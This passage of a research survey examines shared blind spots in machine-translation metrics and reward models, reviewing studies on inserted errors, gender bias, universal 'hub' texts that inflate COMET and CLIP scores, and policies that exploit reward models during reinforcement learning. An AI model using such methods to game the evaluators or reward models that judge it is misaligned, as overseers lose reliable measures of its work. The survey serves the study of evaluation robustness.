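The four metrics at the bottom, all built on XLM-R or the related InfoXLM, ranked systems less accurately than the lexical metrics chrF and spBLEU. xCOMET-XXL did worse than the older and much smaller COMET-22. These results would be expected if developers had optimised their systems for XLM-R metrics, especially xCOMET. But the 2026 task also added unfamiliar languages and asked systems to follow instructions about style, terminology and format that these metrics do not take as input. The reprinted results include no trained metric with another backbone, such as MetricX, so they do not show whether the weakness is specific to XLM-R or shared by metrics trained on WMT ratings.

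Language-model judges did best, but developers now optimise for them too. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates a pool of candidate translations, has language models compare them in pairs, and submits the one that wins the most comparisons. If a similar judge then evaluated that system, its scores would be subject to the same interference that affected COMET's scores for Tower.

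## Tests with deliberately inserted errors

Competition results can show that a metric misjudged a system, but they rarely show which errors misled it. A more direct test takes a good text, inserts one known error and checks whether the metric's score falls. If $h$ is the original translation, $\tilde h$ the damaged copy, $x$ the source and $r$ the reference, metric $M$ passes when

$$M(x,\tilde h,r)<M(x,h,r)$$

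The tester already knows that the damaged text is worse than the original, so the test needs no human ratings and avoids their noise and bias. Running several metrics on the same damaged texts gives a table of failures, with a row for each kind of error and a column for each metric. Metrics that fail in the same row share that blind spot. If the table has a row for each text instead, the phi coefficient measures how strongly two metrics' failures are correlated.

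In a test at WMT in 2021, COMET usually scored a correct translation above one with swapped numbers. But a metric can pass such a test and still penalise a wrong number so lightly that slightly better wording offsets the penalty.

### Wrong numbers and names in COMET

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, found that COMET often picked translations with wrong numbers or names, even when most of the candidates had the right ones. They trained one small system to translate from German into English and another from English into German, sampled 100 translations for each of about 1,000 test sentences, and used different metrics to choose among them. For a German sentence saying that someone called Green left a band in 1970, the lexical metric chrF++ picked a translation with the right year, but COMET picked one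 with 1980.

A program then looked for mismatched numbers in all the chosen translations, and the researchers checked each mismatch by hand.

| Metric that chose the translations | Share of numbers that were wrong |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.4% |
| chrF++ | 4.6% |
| COMET trained on direct assessments | 7.2% |
| COMET trained on MQM ratings | 16.6% |

Both versions of COMET encode text with XLM-R, so that shared model alone does not explain why one did so much worse. The pseudo-references explain part of the gap. When the researchers instead chose the sample closest to two human references, the two versions matched numbers about equally well in English (90.8 and 91.4 out of 100) and differed by less than 3 points in German. Both still did worse than chrF++.

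To measure the weakness directly, Amrhein and Sennrich inserted errors into the human translations. They changed a digit in a number, a letter in a name or a letter in some other noun, or replaced the whole item with another of the same kind. The sensitivity of metric $u$ to a change is the average difference that it makes to the score against the 100 samples $Y$:

$$\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y\in Y}\big[u(x,\tilde h,y)-u(x,h,y)\big]$$

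The table gives the results for the version trained on direct assessments. The last row also covers added and deleted characters.

| Change | Numbers | Names | Other nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One character substituted, English text | −0.024 | −0.056 | −0.270 |
| One character substituted, German text | −0.011 | −0.064 | −0.180 |
| Whole item replaced, English text | −0.064 | −0.122 | −0.320 |
| Whole item replaced, German text | −0.040 | −0.103 | −0.347 |
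| Average of all changes | −0.037 | −0.068 | −0.232 |

The first two rows may exaggerate the difference, because changing a letter often misspells a noun, while changing a digit leaves a valid number. Replacing an entire noun avoids this problem, and it still lowered the score five to nine times as much as replacing an entire number. Switching from one correct human translation to another moved the score up or down by 0.111 on average, so an ordinary difference in wording can easily affect the score more than a wrong digit does.

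The weakness remained when Amrhein and Sennrich compared damaged translations with human references instead of samples. The average penalties were then 0.068 for numbers, 0.123 for names and 0.360 for other nouns. BLEU, by contrast, penalised changes to numbers and names more than changes to other nouns.

### Retraining to remove the weakness

COMET's training data may contain too few translations with wrong numbers for the metric to learn how serious these errors are. To test this, Amrhein and Sennrich added about 61,000 damaged translations to the 640,000 rated ones in the training data. They gave each damaged translation the human rating of its original, minus a fixed penalty. The next table shows the average sensitivity of the retrained metrics.

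| Penalty in training | Numbers | Names | Other nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original COMET | −0.037 | −0.068 | −0.232 |
| 0.2 | −0.047 | −0.069 | −0.219 |
| 0.5 | −0.219 | −0.198 | −0.279 |
| 0.8 | −0.393 | −0.343 | −0.337 |

Sensitivity to numbers rose more than tenfold with the largest penalty and overtook sensitivity to other nouns. But a substituted digit still lowered the score less than a substituted letter in a noun (0.305 against 0.394 in English). MBR decoding with the retrained metric produced correct numbers and names more often than with the original COMET. It still did worse than with either BLEU or chrF++ for translation into German, and worse than with one of them for translation into English. Using a larger share of damaged examples did not help further.

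Amrhein and Sennrich suggest that XLM-R learns very similar representations for different numbers and for rare names, and that later training cannot easily separate them. If so, other metrics built on XLM-R should have the same weakness. But the study covers only COMET, with one encoder and one language pair. The training data also matter, since a fairly small addition to them changed the metric's behaviour a great deal while the encoder's architecture and pretraining stayed the same.

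Retraining changed the metric's average correlation with human ratings of whole systems by at most 0.006, even though the metric became ten times as sensitive to wrong numbers. A developer who validated metrics only by this correlation would have seen almost no difference between the two versions.

### The same errors for many metrics

He, Zhang and colleagues tested a much wider range of metrics in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022). They damaged 1,000 Wikipedia passages (standing in for freely generated text), summaries of 100 news articles, 1,000 German-to-English translations and 100 longer translations of TED talks. Ten of their tests damaged fluency, for example by deleting articles such as "the", and eight damaged consistency, for example by negating sentences. Further tests targeted suspected weaknesses of particular metrics. A metric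 failed if the damaged texts did not score lower on average than the originals, or if heavier damage did not lower the score further.

GPT-PPL measures how predictable a text is to GPT-2, and MLM-PPL does the same with RoBERTa. UniEval uses the language model T5 to answer yes-or-no questions about a summary, and PRISM uses a translation model to judge whether one sentence paraphrases another. MAUVE compares a set of generated texts with a set of human ones. ROUGE is a lexical metric for summaries.

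The metrics passed most of the tests. The table shows the main failures, some of which affected only certain variants or tasks.

| Inserted fault | Metrics that failed | Their pretrained models |
|---|---|---|
| End of the text cut off | BERTScore, BARTScore, COMET-QE, PRISM-QE, UniEval, MAUVE, ROUGE | RoBERTa, BART, XLM-R, PRISM's own model, T5, GPT-2, none |
| Last few words repeated | GPT-PPL, MLM-PPL, BARTScore | GPT-2, RoBERTa, BART |
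| Random string of common phrases | GPT-PPL, MLM-PPL | GPT-2, RoBERTa |
| Source text copied as the output | COMET-QE, BARTScore, BERTScore, UniEval | XLM-R, BART, RoBERTa, T5 |
| Words replaced with plausible but wrong ones | COMET-QE | XLM-R |
| Sentences put in the wrong order | MAUVE, BARTScore | GPT-2 and RoBERTa, BART |
| Nonsense at the start or in the middle | MAUVE | GPT-2 |
| Summary replaced with praise for itself | UniEval | T5 |

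Most rows of the table contain several pretrained models. But even ROUGE, which uses no pretrained model, failed the test in which the end of a text was cut off. He et al. suggest that different summaries of an article tend to overlap more at the beginning than at the end, so cutting the end raises precision, which can cancel out the loss of recall. All the metrics passed this test on single translated sentences, where the original and the reference were very similar.

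Repetition fooled GPT-PPL, MLM-PPL and BARTScore, which have different backbones but all give higher scores to more probable text. Repeating the last four tokens 30 times raised the average GPT-PPL score from −21.8 to −8.1 (higher is better). BERTScore normally uses the same model as MLM-PPL, RoBERTa-large, but it isn't among the metrics that failed this test. The comparison is imperfect because He and colleagues tested BERTScore and MLM-PPL on different tasks.

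COMET and COMET-QE, its reference-free version, allow a closer comparison because both use XLM-R. When the German source replaced the English translation, COMET-QE's average score rose from 0.114 to 0.126, while COMET's fell from 0.531 to −0.079. He et al. attribute COMET-QE's failure to its multilingual encoder and the lack of any check on the output language. A multilingual encoder can represent a sentence and its translation similarly, so a copy of the source may look like an excellent translation. COMET has the same kind of encoder, but its English reference apparently prevented the failure.

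The same thing happened when He et al. used RoBERTa to replace words with plausible alternatives. In one case, "A security service monitors the curfew" became "The security force enforced the laws", and the COMET-QE score rose by 3%. Reference-based COMET passed this test too.

UniEval failed because of its question-and-answer format. A fake summary containing only the claim that it was coherent, consistent and relevant scored 0.905, compared with 0.864 for the real summaries. Its ROUGE score was 0.126, compared with 0.286 for the real summaries, so even a simple lexical metric would have detected the problem.

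### The same metric on a different pretrained model

He et al. also ran MAUVE with three different pretrained models. MAUVE represents each text by the model's vector for the last token, then compares the distribution of these vectors with the distribution for human texts. It is not trained on human ratings, so differences between the three versions cannot come from rating data or a training objective for the metric.

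In each passage, the researchers either shuffled ten consecutive tokens or replaced them with random ones. The table shows the resulting scores, where 1 is best.

| Damage | GPT-2 | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.961 | 0.969 | 0.966 |
| Random tokens at the start | 0.949 | 0.037 | 0.025 |
| Random tokens in the middle | 0.898 | 0.100 | 0.032 |
| Random tokens at the end | 0.005 | 0.036 | 0.010 |
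| Shuffled tokens at the start | 0.916 | 0.342 | 0.044 |
| Shuffled tokens in the middle | 0.943 | 0.603 | 0.164 |
| Shuffled tokens at the end | 0.020 | 0.242 | 0.041 |

Nonsense at the start of a passage hardly affected MAUVE's score with GPT-2, the default model, but made it collapse with RoBERTa or ELECTRA. He et al. found that GPT-2 relies mostly on nearby earlier tokens when it processes each token, so its vector for the last token may contain little information about the start of the passage.

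Changing the model did not remove every blind spot. MAUVE failed to penalise sentences in the wrong order when it used either GPT-2 or RoBERTa, but it did penalise them with ELECTRA, perhaps because ELECTRA is pretrained to detect tokens that another model has replaced. MAUVE with ELECTRA also agreed best with human judgements of how human-like, interesting and sensible the texts were, although that comparison covered few text generators. However, it penalised some small faults, such as missing articles, much more heavily than other metrics did.

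This is good evidence that a pretrained model can cause a blind spot, but not every metric that uses the model may have it. GPT-PPL uses the same GPT-2-large model as MAUVE, yet it isn't among the metrics that missed nonsense at the start. GPT-PPL adds up the improbability of every token, so random words lower the score wherever they occur. MAUVE keeps only the last vector, and its blind spot seems to depend on both that design and GPT-2.

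A second swap involved BARTScore. He et al. trained two sizes of BART and two of T5 on the same news summaries, then used each model both to write summaries and to score them. The scores below are average log probabilities, so values closer to zero are better.

| Summaries written by | Scored by BART-base | Scored by BART-large | Scored by T5-small | Scored by T5-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | −0.270 | −0.357 | −0.359 | −0.335 |
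| BART-large | −0.361 | −0.278 | −0.397 | −0.344 |
| T5-small | −0.367 | −0.390 | −0.227 | −0.331 |
| T5-base | −0.392 | −0.389 | −0.362 | −0.226 |

Every model gave its own summaries the best score, so changing the backbone changed the ranking. The setup partly explains this, because each system searched for summaries to which its own model assigned high probability. He et al. add that the preference extends to other sizes of the same model. This is clear for BART but not for T5, since T5-small scored the BART-base summaries slightly above those from T5-base.

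### Gender and other social biases

*BERTScore is Unfair* (2022) tests whether metrics respond to words that should make no difference. One of its references reads "The CEO helped the nurse because the nurse needed help". One candidate replaces the second "the nurse" with "she", and the other replaces it with "he". The reference doesn't indicate the nurse's gender, but BERTScore gave the "she" version 72.5 out of 100 and the "he" version 53.4.

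The study used 396 such pairs for gender and smaller sets for race, religion, age, physical appearance and socioeconomic status. It rescaled each metric's scores to run from 0 to 100 and defined bias as the average absolute difference within pairs:

$$\text{Bias}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\hat S_{i,1}-\hat S_{i,2}\right|$$

For gender, the lexical metrics scored below 1.3, probably because "he" and "she" are equally poor matches for "the nurse" when a metric only counts words or characters. The neural metrics scored much higher. Three of them ran on the same BERT models, so the effects of backbone and design can be compared.

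| Metric | DistilBERT | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 8.36 | 8.73 | 4.39 |
| MoverScore | 13.24 | 11.36 | 6.68 |
| BLEURT | – | 29.97 | 27.08 |

With BERT-base, BLEURT's gender bias was more than three times BERTScore's. The paper concludes that a metric's design affects its fairness more than the choice of pretrained model does, and suggests that BLEURT picked up additional bias from its training on human ratings. Switching from BERT-base to BERT-large still cut the bias by 50% in BERTScore and 41% in MoverScore, which both match the vectors of individual tokens, but by only 10% in BLEURT.

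The study then replaced BERT-large with two variants that other researchers had trained to reduce gender bias. They made one by continuing BERT's pretraining while randomly switching off more of the network, and the other by pretraining a new model on text with gendered words swapped.

| Encoder | BERTScore gender bias | MoverScore gender bias |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 4.39 | 6.68 |
| More of the network switched off | 2.98 | 3.43 |
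| Gendered words swapped in pretraining | 2.09 | 1.86 |

The bias fell by between 32% and 72%, while agreement with human ratings of translations hardly changed. Neither metric learns from human ratings, so the improvement must have come from the encoder. This is stronger evidence for a shared blind spot than the MAUVE experiment, because changing one component reduced the same fault in two metrics.

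However, the bias measure ignores direction, so two metrics with equal scores could favour opposite candidates. Counting only differences in the direction of the stereotype lowered MoverScore's bias score on DistilBERT from 13.24 to 1.67. Although the metrics' faults decreased together, the study also does not report how often they made the same mistake on the same pair.

The study also reduced gender bias in BLEURT without replacing its BERT backbone. It added small trainable modules and left BERT's weights unchanged, which lowered the bias from 29.97 to 10.46 and improved the metric's correlation with human ratings.

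### Backbone or design?

Larger collections of translation errors might better show whether failures cluster by backbone. *ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) covers 68 kinds of translation error, from altered characters to mistakes that only someone with real-world knowledge would notice. Each example pairs a good translation with an incorrect one. *ACES* tested many metrics, including that year's WMT competition entries, and a follow-up, *ACES* (2023), applied the collection to the next round.

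Grouping such results by backbone would not show whether the backbone causes the shared blind spots, because competing metrics built on XLM-R often also share developers, software and WMT ratings. The same problem affects comparisons of finished metrics on the WMT25 challenge sets and on DEMETR, a similar collection.

The recommendations from Amrhein and colleagues point to both metric design and the encoders as causes. They advise developers to give more weight to the source and less to surface overlap with the reference, which is a matter of design. They also call for information about individual languages beyond what multilingual embeddings provide, which suggests a limitation of the encoders. Their third recommendation, to combine metrics with different strengths, would make sense in either case.

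*Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks* (2023) provides another example of metrics with different backbones behaving alike. It altered words and characters in translations and scored them with BERTScore, BLEURT and COMET. BLEURT and COMET, the two that learn from human ratings, were more susceptible to the changes when the original translations were good. Metrics also sometimes penalised a harmless change much more than people did, which is the opposite of a blind spot.

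On the whole, the failures found so far are more closely associated with a metric's design than with its pretrained model. Metrics often miss the same error despite using different pretrained models, and those that share a model often differ in which errors they miss. But the experiments with MAUVE and the modified BERT encoders show that the pretrained model can strongly affect whether a metric detects particular errors. Neither experiment included the XLM-R metrics that dominate translation evaluation.

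### Errors that nobody thought to insert

A test with inserted errors can reveal only the weaknesses its designers thought to check. He et al. warn that a metric may pass all their tests and still have blind spots, and that their artificial errors do not cover real mistakes well. BLEU passed all their translation tests, although neural metrics usually agree better with human ratings. MBR decoding partly avoids the problem because it exposes errors in the translations that the metric scores highly. Amrhein and Sennrich did not need to suspect that COMET tolerated wrong numbers to find them in translations selected with it.

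Zouhar and colleagues gave COMET empty translations and found that it assigned them positive scores, which varied with the source sentence. They recommend setting the score of an empty translation to zero before averaging.

Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2025), in *Hacking Neural Evaluation Metrics with Single Hub Text*, searched for a single text that COMET-22 would score highly as a translation of any sentence, rather than inserting a particular error. Yan and colleagues had found such universal translations for BLEURT by training a translation system, but this search did not need one. They first looked for a vector that COMET's scoring layer would rate highly against many sources and references. They then looked for a text that the encoder would map close to that vector, and improved the text one token at a time.

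The researchers made a separate text for each target language and tested it on sentences not used in the search. The table compares these texts with real translations by the small model M2M100.

| Output | English–Japanese COMET | English–Japanese chrF | English–German COMET | English–German chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2M100 translations | 71.4 | 21.4 | 66.0 | 46.6 |
| One text for every sentence | 79.1 | 2.7 | 67.8 | 12.6 |

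The Japanese text was a meaningless mixture of several languages, but it scored higher than the real translations on COMET. On the sentences used for the search, it would have placed above six of the systems in the 2023 WMT competition. In other language pairs, it scored only between 60.7 and 63.4, below M2M100 each time. A more natural-sounding text from an earlier stage of the search scored only 61.3 for English–Japanese.

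Deguchi and colleagues scored the texts only with COMET-22 and chrF, so it is unknown whether other metrics with an XLM-R backbone would also overrate them. The search exploited COMET's scoring layer as well as its encoder. The best vector for English–German scored 97.1, far above any text the researchers found, so the scoring layer gave a high score to a single vector for almost every sentence. A metric with the same encoder but a different scoring layer might give the texts low scores. Testing them on UniTE and CometKiwi would be an easy way to find out how far the weakness extends.

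The same kind of search works on image captions. A metric called CLIPScore rates how well a caption fits an image, using models such as CLIP that represent images and text as vectors in the same space. In a June 2026 talk, *単一のhubテキストがCLIPを壊す* ("A single hub text breaks CLIP"), Deguchi (2026) described results for CLIP and nine related models. With all ten models, a single meaningless text had a higher average score than human-written captions on the main image collection. On a second collection, it did so with five of the ten.

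These results show that the weakness is common among models of this type, but not that the models share a blind spot. The search ran separately for each model, and the talk reports no test of whether text found for one model also deceives another. Deguchi suggests combining several models as a defence, which would work only if a text that deceives one does not also deceive the rest.

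## Experiments that change only the pretrained model

COMET and UniTE scores moved together during training, but the two metrics share more than a pretrained model. MetricX scores often rose along with xCOMET scores even though those metrics use different pretrained models. To isolate the pretrained model's effect, researchers would have to replace it, keep the ratings and training objective fixed, and check whether the metrics' errors overlap less.

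Published translation metrics rarely allow a comparison in which only the pretrained model changes, because developers tend to change several components at once. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes a new version of MetricX that replaces mT5 with Gemma 3. The developers also switched to an encoder-only network, whereas mT5 has an encoder and a decoder. They report better agreement with human ratings of individual segments, but, as with UniTE's trial of InfoXLM, they do not report whether the two versions make the same mistakes.

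It is also hard to isolate the pretrained model's effect by comparing metrics from different developers. *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data* (2026) uses ReMedy, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX, but no two of these metrics differ only in their pretrained model. ReMedy, for example, is built on Gemma 2, but it also learns from comparisons between translations instead of fitting their scores.

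The best controlled experiments therefore come from outside translation.

### Reward models with different pretraining seeds

A reward model scores a language model's responses to prompts. Developers build one much like a regression metric, by taking a pretrained model, adding a layer that outputs a single number and fine-tuning it on human judgements. They then train a language model to get high rewards, or sample several responses and keep the one with the highest reward. The second method, called best-of-$n$, works like QE reranking.

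The human judgements are usually comparisons between two responses. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, training assumes that people prefer $y_2$ to $y_1$ with probability

$$P(y_2\text{ preferred})=\sigma\big(r(x,y_2)-r(x,y_1)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The copies of each size differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of text drawn from the pretraining corpus. For each of three tasks, the researchers then fine-tuned every copy five times with different seeds, which produced 25 reward models per size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant,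 and writing news summaries that were factually consistent with the article. For the third task, they trained the reward models to judge whether one text follows from another, instead of using preferences.

On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. The table shows the mean accuracy and the standard deviation, in percent.

| Size | Reddit summaries | Helpful dialogue | Factual consistency |
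|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8 ± 0.3 | 66.7 ± 0.7 | 86.7 ± 0.9 |
| 770 million | 69.3 ± 0.7 | 68.5 ± 0.4 | 88.3 ± 1.2 |
| 3 billion | 71.4 ± 0.8 | 69.2 ± 0.6 | 91.3 ± 0.5 |

The models' scores diverged when Eisenstein and colleagues used the models to select responses. With 16 candidate summaries and 3-billion-parameter models, the chosen summary received an average reward of 2.45 from the model that chose it, 2.26 from models with the same pretraining and 2.02 from models with different pretraining. A randomly sampled summary received 0.67. The averages of 2.26 and 2.02 are for the same summaries, so a difference in quality cannot explain the gap between them. Neither can the preference data or the training objective, which were the same for every model. Models with the same pretraining must share some errors that the others lack.

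The next table gives these results as transfer shares, as was done earlier for translation metrics, but with gains measured from a random response instead of a greedy translation. The last two columns show how often two models chose the same response out of the 16, which would happen 6% of the time by chance.

| Task | Size | Transfer share, same pretraining | Transfer share, different pretraining | Same choice, same pretraining | Same choice, different pretraining |
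|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 220 million | 95% | 81% | 70% | 45% |
| Summaries | 770 million | 93% | 75% | 65% | 39% |
| Summaries | 3 billion | 89% | 76% | 57% | 40% |
| Dialogue | 220 million | 93% | 79% | 62% | 41% |
| Dialogue | 770 million | 90% | 80% | 58% | 41% |
| Dialogue | 3 billion | 89% | 81% | 55% | 44% |

Models with different pretraining ranked different responses first more than half the time in every row, although they were trained on the same preference data and were about equally accurate.

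In the variance model, the transfer share is the fraction of a score's variance that two models have in common. For the largest summary models, about 76% of the variance was common to all 25 models, 13% only to models with the same pretraining, and 11% was specific to one fine-tuning run. The 76% includes both genuine quality and any errors that all 25 models share, in unknown proportions. In five of the six rows, the pretraining seed accounted for more of the variance than the fine-tuning seed.

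Changing a seed alters much less than replacing XLM-R with mT5, because all the copies of a given size had the same architecture, tokeniser and pretraining corpus. If even this makes errors overlap less, replacing the backbone would probably reduce the overlap at least as much, though the experiment did not test that.

Reward models also disagreed more as a language model was trained to score highly on one of them. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per post at intervals during reinforcement learning and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlations fell as training went on, especially when the penalty for moving away from the original language model was weak. Reward models with different pretraining agreed less than those with the same pretraining.

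### What ensembles corrected and what they missed

Eisenstein and colleagues next tested whether combining reward models would prevent a language model from exploiting their errors. They compared ensembles of five reward models that had the same pretraining to ensembles of five that had different pretraining. Training depends only on the differences between rewards, so two reward models can fit the preferences equally well even if one scores every response to a prompt higher. To make the scores comparable, the researchers added a small penalty that kept the sum of the rewards for each pair of responses close to zero.

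The table shows how often a larger T5 model, with 11 billion parameters and trained on the same preference data, scored the selected response higher than one from the original language model. Each selected response came from a set of 64 summaries or 32 dialogue responses. The ensembles averaged their members' rewards.

| Task | Size | One reward model | Five with the same pretraining | Five with different pretraining |
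|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries | 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries | 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue | 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Dialogue | 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Dialogue | 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Five reward models with different pretraining did best in every row. They also did better in reinforcement learning. For dialogue with the smallest reward models, halving the penalty for moving away from the original language model lowered the evaluator's score from 1.75 to 1.22 with these five, from 1.50 to 0.04 with five that had the same pretraining, and from 1.03 to −0.35 with a single reward model.

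An evaluator trained on the same preferences as the reward models could share their errors, so Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM 2, a Google language model that was not trained on the preference data, to judge the largest models' results. PaLM 2's judgments confirmed that the ensembles with different pretraining were better at selecting summaries, but showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble for selecting dialogue responses. They also showed more deterioration during reinforcement learning than the T5 evaluator's scores did, which suggests that the T5 evaluator scored the results too highly.

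Neither kind of ensemble eliminated the problem. Reinforcement learning changed the outputs in ways that the human preferences did not justify, and ensembles with different pretraining rewarded the changes:

- In dialogue, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members when used alone. In the preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists.
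- Reddit summaries became about twice as long and copied passages about twice as long from the original post. People had only slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying.
- News summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary has less in it that can be wrong.

These errors persisted when the pretraining seed changed, so they cannot come from one particular set of pretrained weights. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the language model moved far from the training data, into a region where all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong way. The cause might be the preference data, the objective, or the architecture and corpus, all of which the reward models shared. The preference data are a plausible source of the length and copying errors, since they lean slightly in that direction. They are a less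 obvious source of the lists, which were equally common among preferred and rejected answers.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found a similar exaggeration in four reward models trained on the same preference dataset. It compared how strongly certain features of a response were linked to human preferences and to the models' choices, and concluded that the models often relied on them too heavily.

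### Reward models built on different language models

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, by Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), comes closest to a full test of both causes. They compared ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded each model's reward for every word in its vocabulary. Llama reward models gave relatively high rewards to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while Gemma reward models gave them to words about relationships, such as "love". The difference was medium-sized (Cohen's $d$ of 0.40 to 0.43), and it reversed when they asked for the worst thing ever.

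The ten models came from several developers, so this comparison alone has the same weakness as a comparison of published translation metrics. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using identical settings and one of two non-overlapping preference datasets. The difference between Llama and Gemma appeared again, and it persisted when they changed the source and amount of data. The language models showed the same difference before any reward training, in the probabilities they assigned to the same words.

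This design varies both the pretrained model and the human judgements, and translation research has no equivalent. However, the design measures preferences that have no right answer, such as preferring "love" to "freedom". The results therefore show that preferences can survive fine-tuning, but not how often two reward models overrate the same bad response.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) also found that both the base model and the preference data had an effect. Reward models ranked responses from their own base language model, or a related one, somewhat higher than other reward models did, even when the comparison grouped the models by preference data. Reward models trained on data from Tulu, an open family of language models, favoured Tulu's responses more than reward models trained on another collection did.

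For some faults, the pretrained model seems to make little difference. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, trained reward models on upvoted answers from a legal advice forum. They then put "I am a woman." before one copy of an answer and "I am a man." before another. An unbiased reward model would prefer each version half the time, but one built on Llama 2 preferred the "woman" version about 90% of the time.

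Kumar and colleagues repeated the test with seven pretrained models, ranging from 350 million to 13 billion parameters. For every model, the preference rate differed from 50% by an average of 36 to 48 percentage points across comparisons between the two prefixes and no prefix. They take this as a sign that the reward models learned the bias from the dataset. The format of the training examples could also have contributed, since it was the same for all seven. The averages ignore direction, so they do not show whether all seven favoured the same prefix.

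### Replacing the network inside an image metric

Image generation offers a test without any human ratings in the metric. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. It passes both sets through Inception-V3, a network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection, and takes the vector of 2,048 numbers that the network produces just before classification. If $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ are the mean and covariance of the vectors for the real images, and $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$ those for the generated ones, then

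$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Lower values are better. Inception-V3 plays the same role here as the encoder in BERTScore.

Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, suspected that FID depends too heavily on ImageNet's categories, which include seat belts and bow ties but no human faces. They mapped which parts of generated portraits affected FID most and found that these were typically outside the face.

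They then tried to improve FID without improving the images. From images produced by the generator StyleGAN2, they chose a subset that Inception-V3 sorted into the same categories, in the same proportions, as the real images. This lowered FID by about 10%. For a stronger test, they generated 250,000 images and adjusted a weight for each to make FID as low as possible. They then drew 50,000 images at random using these weights and recalculated the distance with other networks in place of Inception-V3.

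| Images | Inception-V3 | ResNet-50 | SwAV | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human faces | −66% | −37% | −13% | −4% |
| Cats | −63% | −42% | −9% | −11% |
| Cars | −63% | −33% | −10% | −5% |
| Places | −72% | −39% | −17% | −11% |
| Dogs | −42% | −17% | −6% | −5% |

A 60% reduction would normally count as a major breakthrough, but Kynkäänniemi and colleagues saw no clear improvement in the images. With CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions and was not trained on ImageNet, most of the apparent gain disappeared. The formula and images were the same in every column, so the differences must come from the networks.

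ResNet-50 is a different network from Inception-V3 but learned to classify the same ImageNet categories, and it still showed roughly half of the false improvement. Changing the network therefore does not fully remove a blind spot if the replacement learned the same task from the same data. This suggests that two translation-metric encoders pretrained on similar text could have the same blind spots even if they share no weights.

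The experiment also included Kernel Inception Distance, which uses the same Inception-V3 vectors with a different formula. The selected images made its scores just as misleading, although nobody had optimised for it. Changing the network, by contrast, removed most of the failure.

The CLIP-based distance could have changed little because CLIP is insensitive to real improvements. However, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues report that it fell by about 40% in another comparison, where they could see that the images were better. That comparison involved Projected FastGAN, a generator trained with help from an ImageNet network. The generator matched StyleGAN2 on FID, but people in an earlier study had judged its faces worse, and its CLIP-based distance was also worse. As with a translation system trained on a metric, the generator had probably learned to reproduce features that the metric's network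 detects.

### Shared ratings as the rival cause

Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, provide some of the best evidence that human ratings can cause shared weaknesses in translation metrics. They collected about 25,000 MQM judgements of biomedical translations by 21 systems in 11 language directions. Biomedical text is unlike the news and other material in WMT's usual ratings, so it was unfamiliar to metrics trained on those ratings. The table shows Kendall's tau between metric and human scores for individual segments.

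| Metric | Backbone | Trained on WMT ratings | WMT test set | Biomedical test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | none | no | 0.134 | 0.213 |
| chrF | none | no | 0.151 | 0.192 |
| BERTScore | XLM-R large | no | 0.216 | 0.227 |
| COMET, 2021 MQM version | XLM-R large | yes | 0.328 | 0.249 |
| COMET-22 | XLM-R large | yes | 0.304 | 0.269 |
| UniTE | XLM-R large | yes | 0.301 | 0.249 |
| BLEURT | not XLM-R | yes | 0.214 | 0.100 |

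BERTScore and COMET used the same pretrained model, but only COMET became less accurate on biomedical text. BLEURT, which uses a different pretrained model, also became less accurate. The decline is therefore more closely associated with training on WMT ratings, which COMET and BLEURT have in common, than with the pretrained model. Training on the ratings was still worthwhile, because COMET remained more accurate than BERTScore on biomedical text.

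Zouhar and colleagues also tested the effects of XLM-R and the ratings separately. Continuing XLM-R's pretraining on biomedical text improved BERTScore but not COMET. When they left XLM-R alone and added 1,000 biomedical ratings to COMET's training data, its correlation on the biomedical test rose from 0.287 to 0.313. With 6,000 ratings, it reached 0.328. They conclude that COMET's weakness came from its training on ratings, not from XLM-R.

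GEMBA's result fits that account less well. GEMBA adds no training on WMT ratings to its underlying model, yet it fell from 0.280 to 0.159. Zouhar and colleagues could not check what data the underlying model had seen. The study also covers only one unfamiliar domain and reports each metric's accuracy, not whether the metrics made errors on the same segments.

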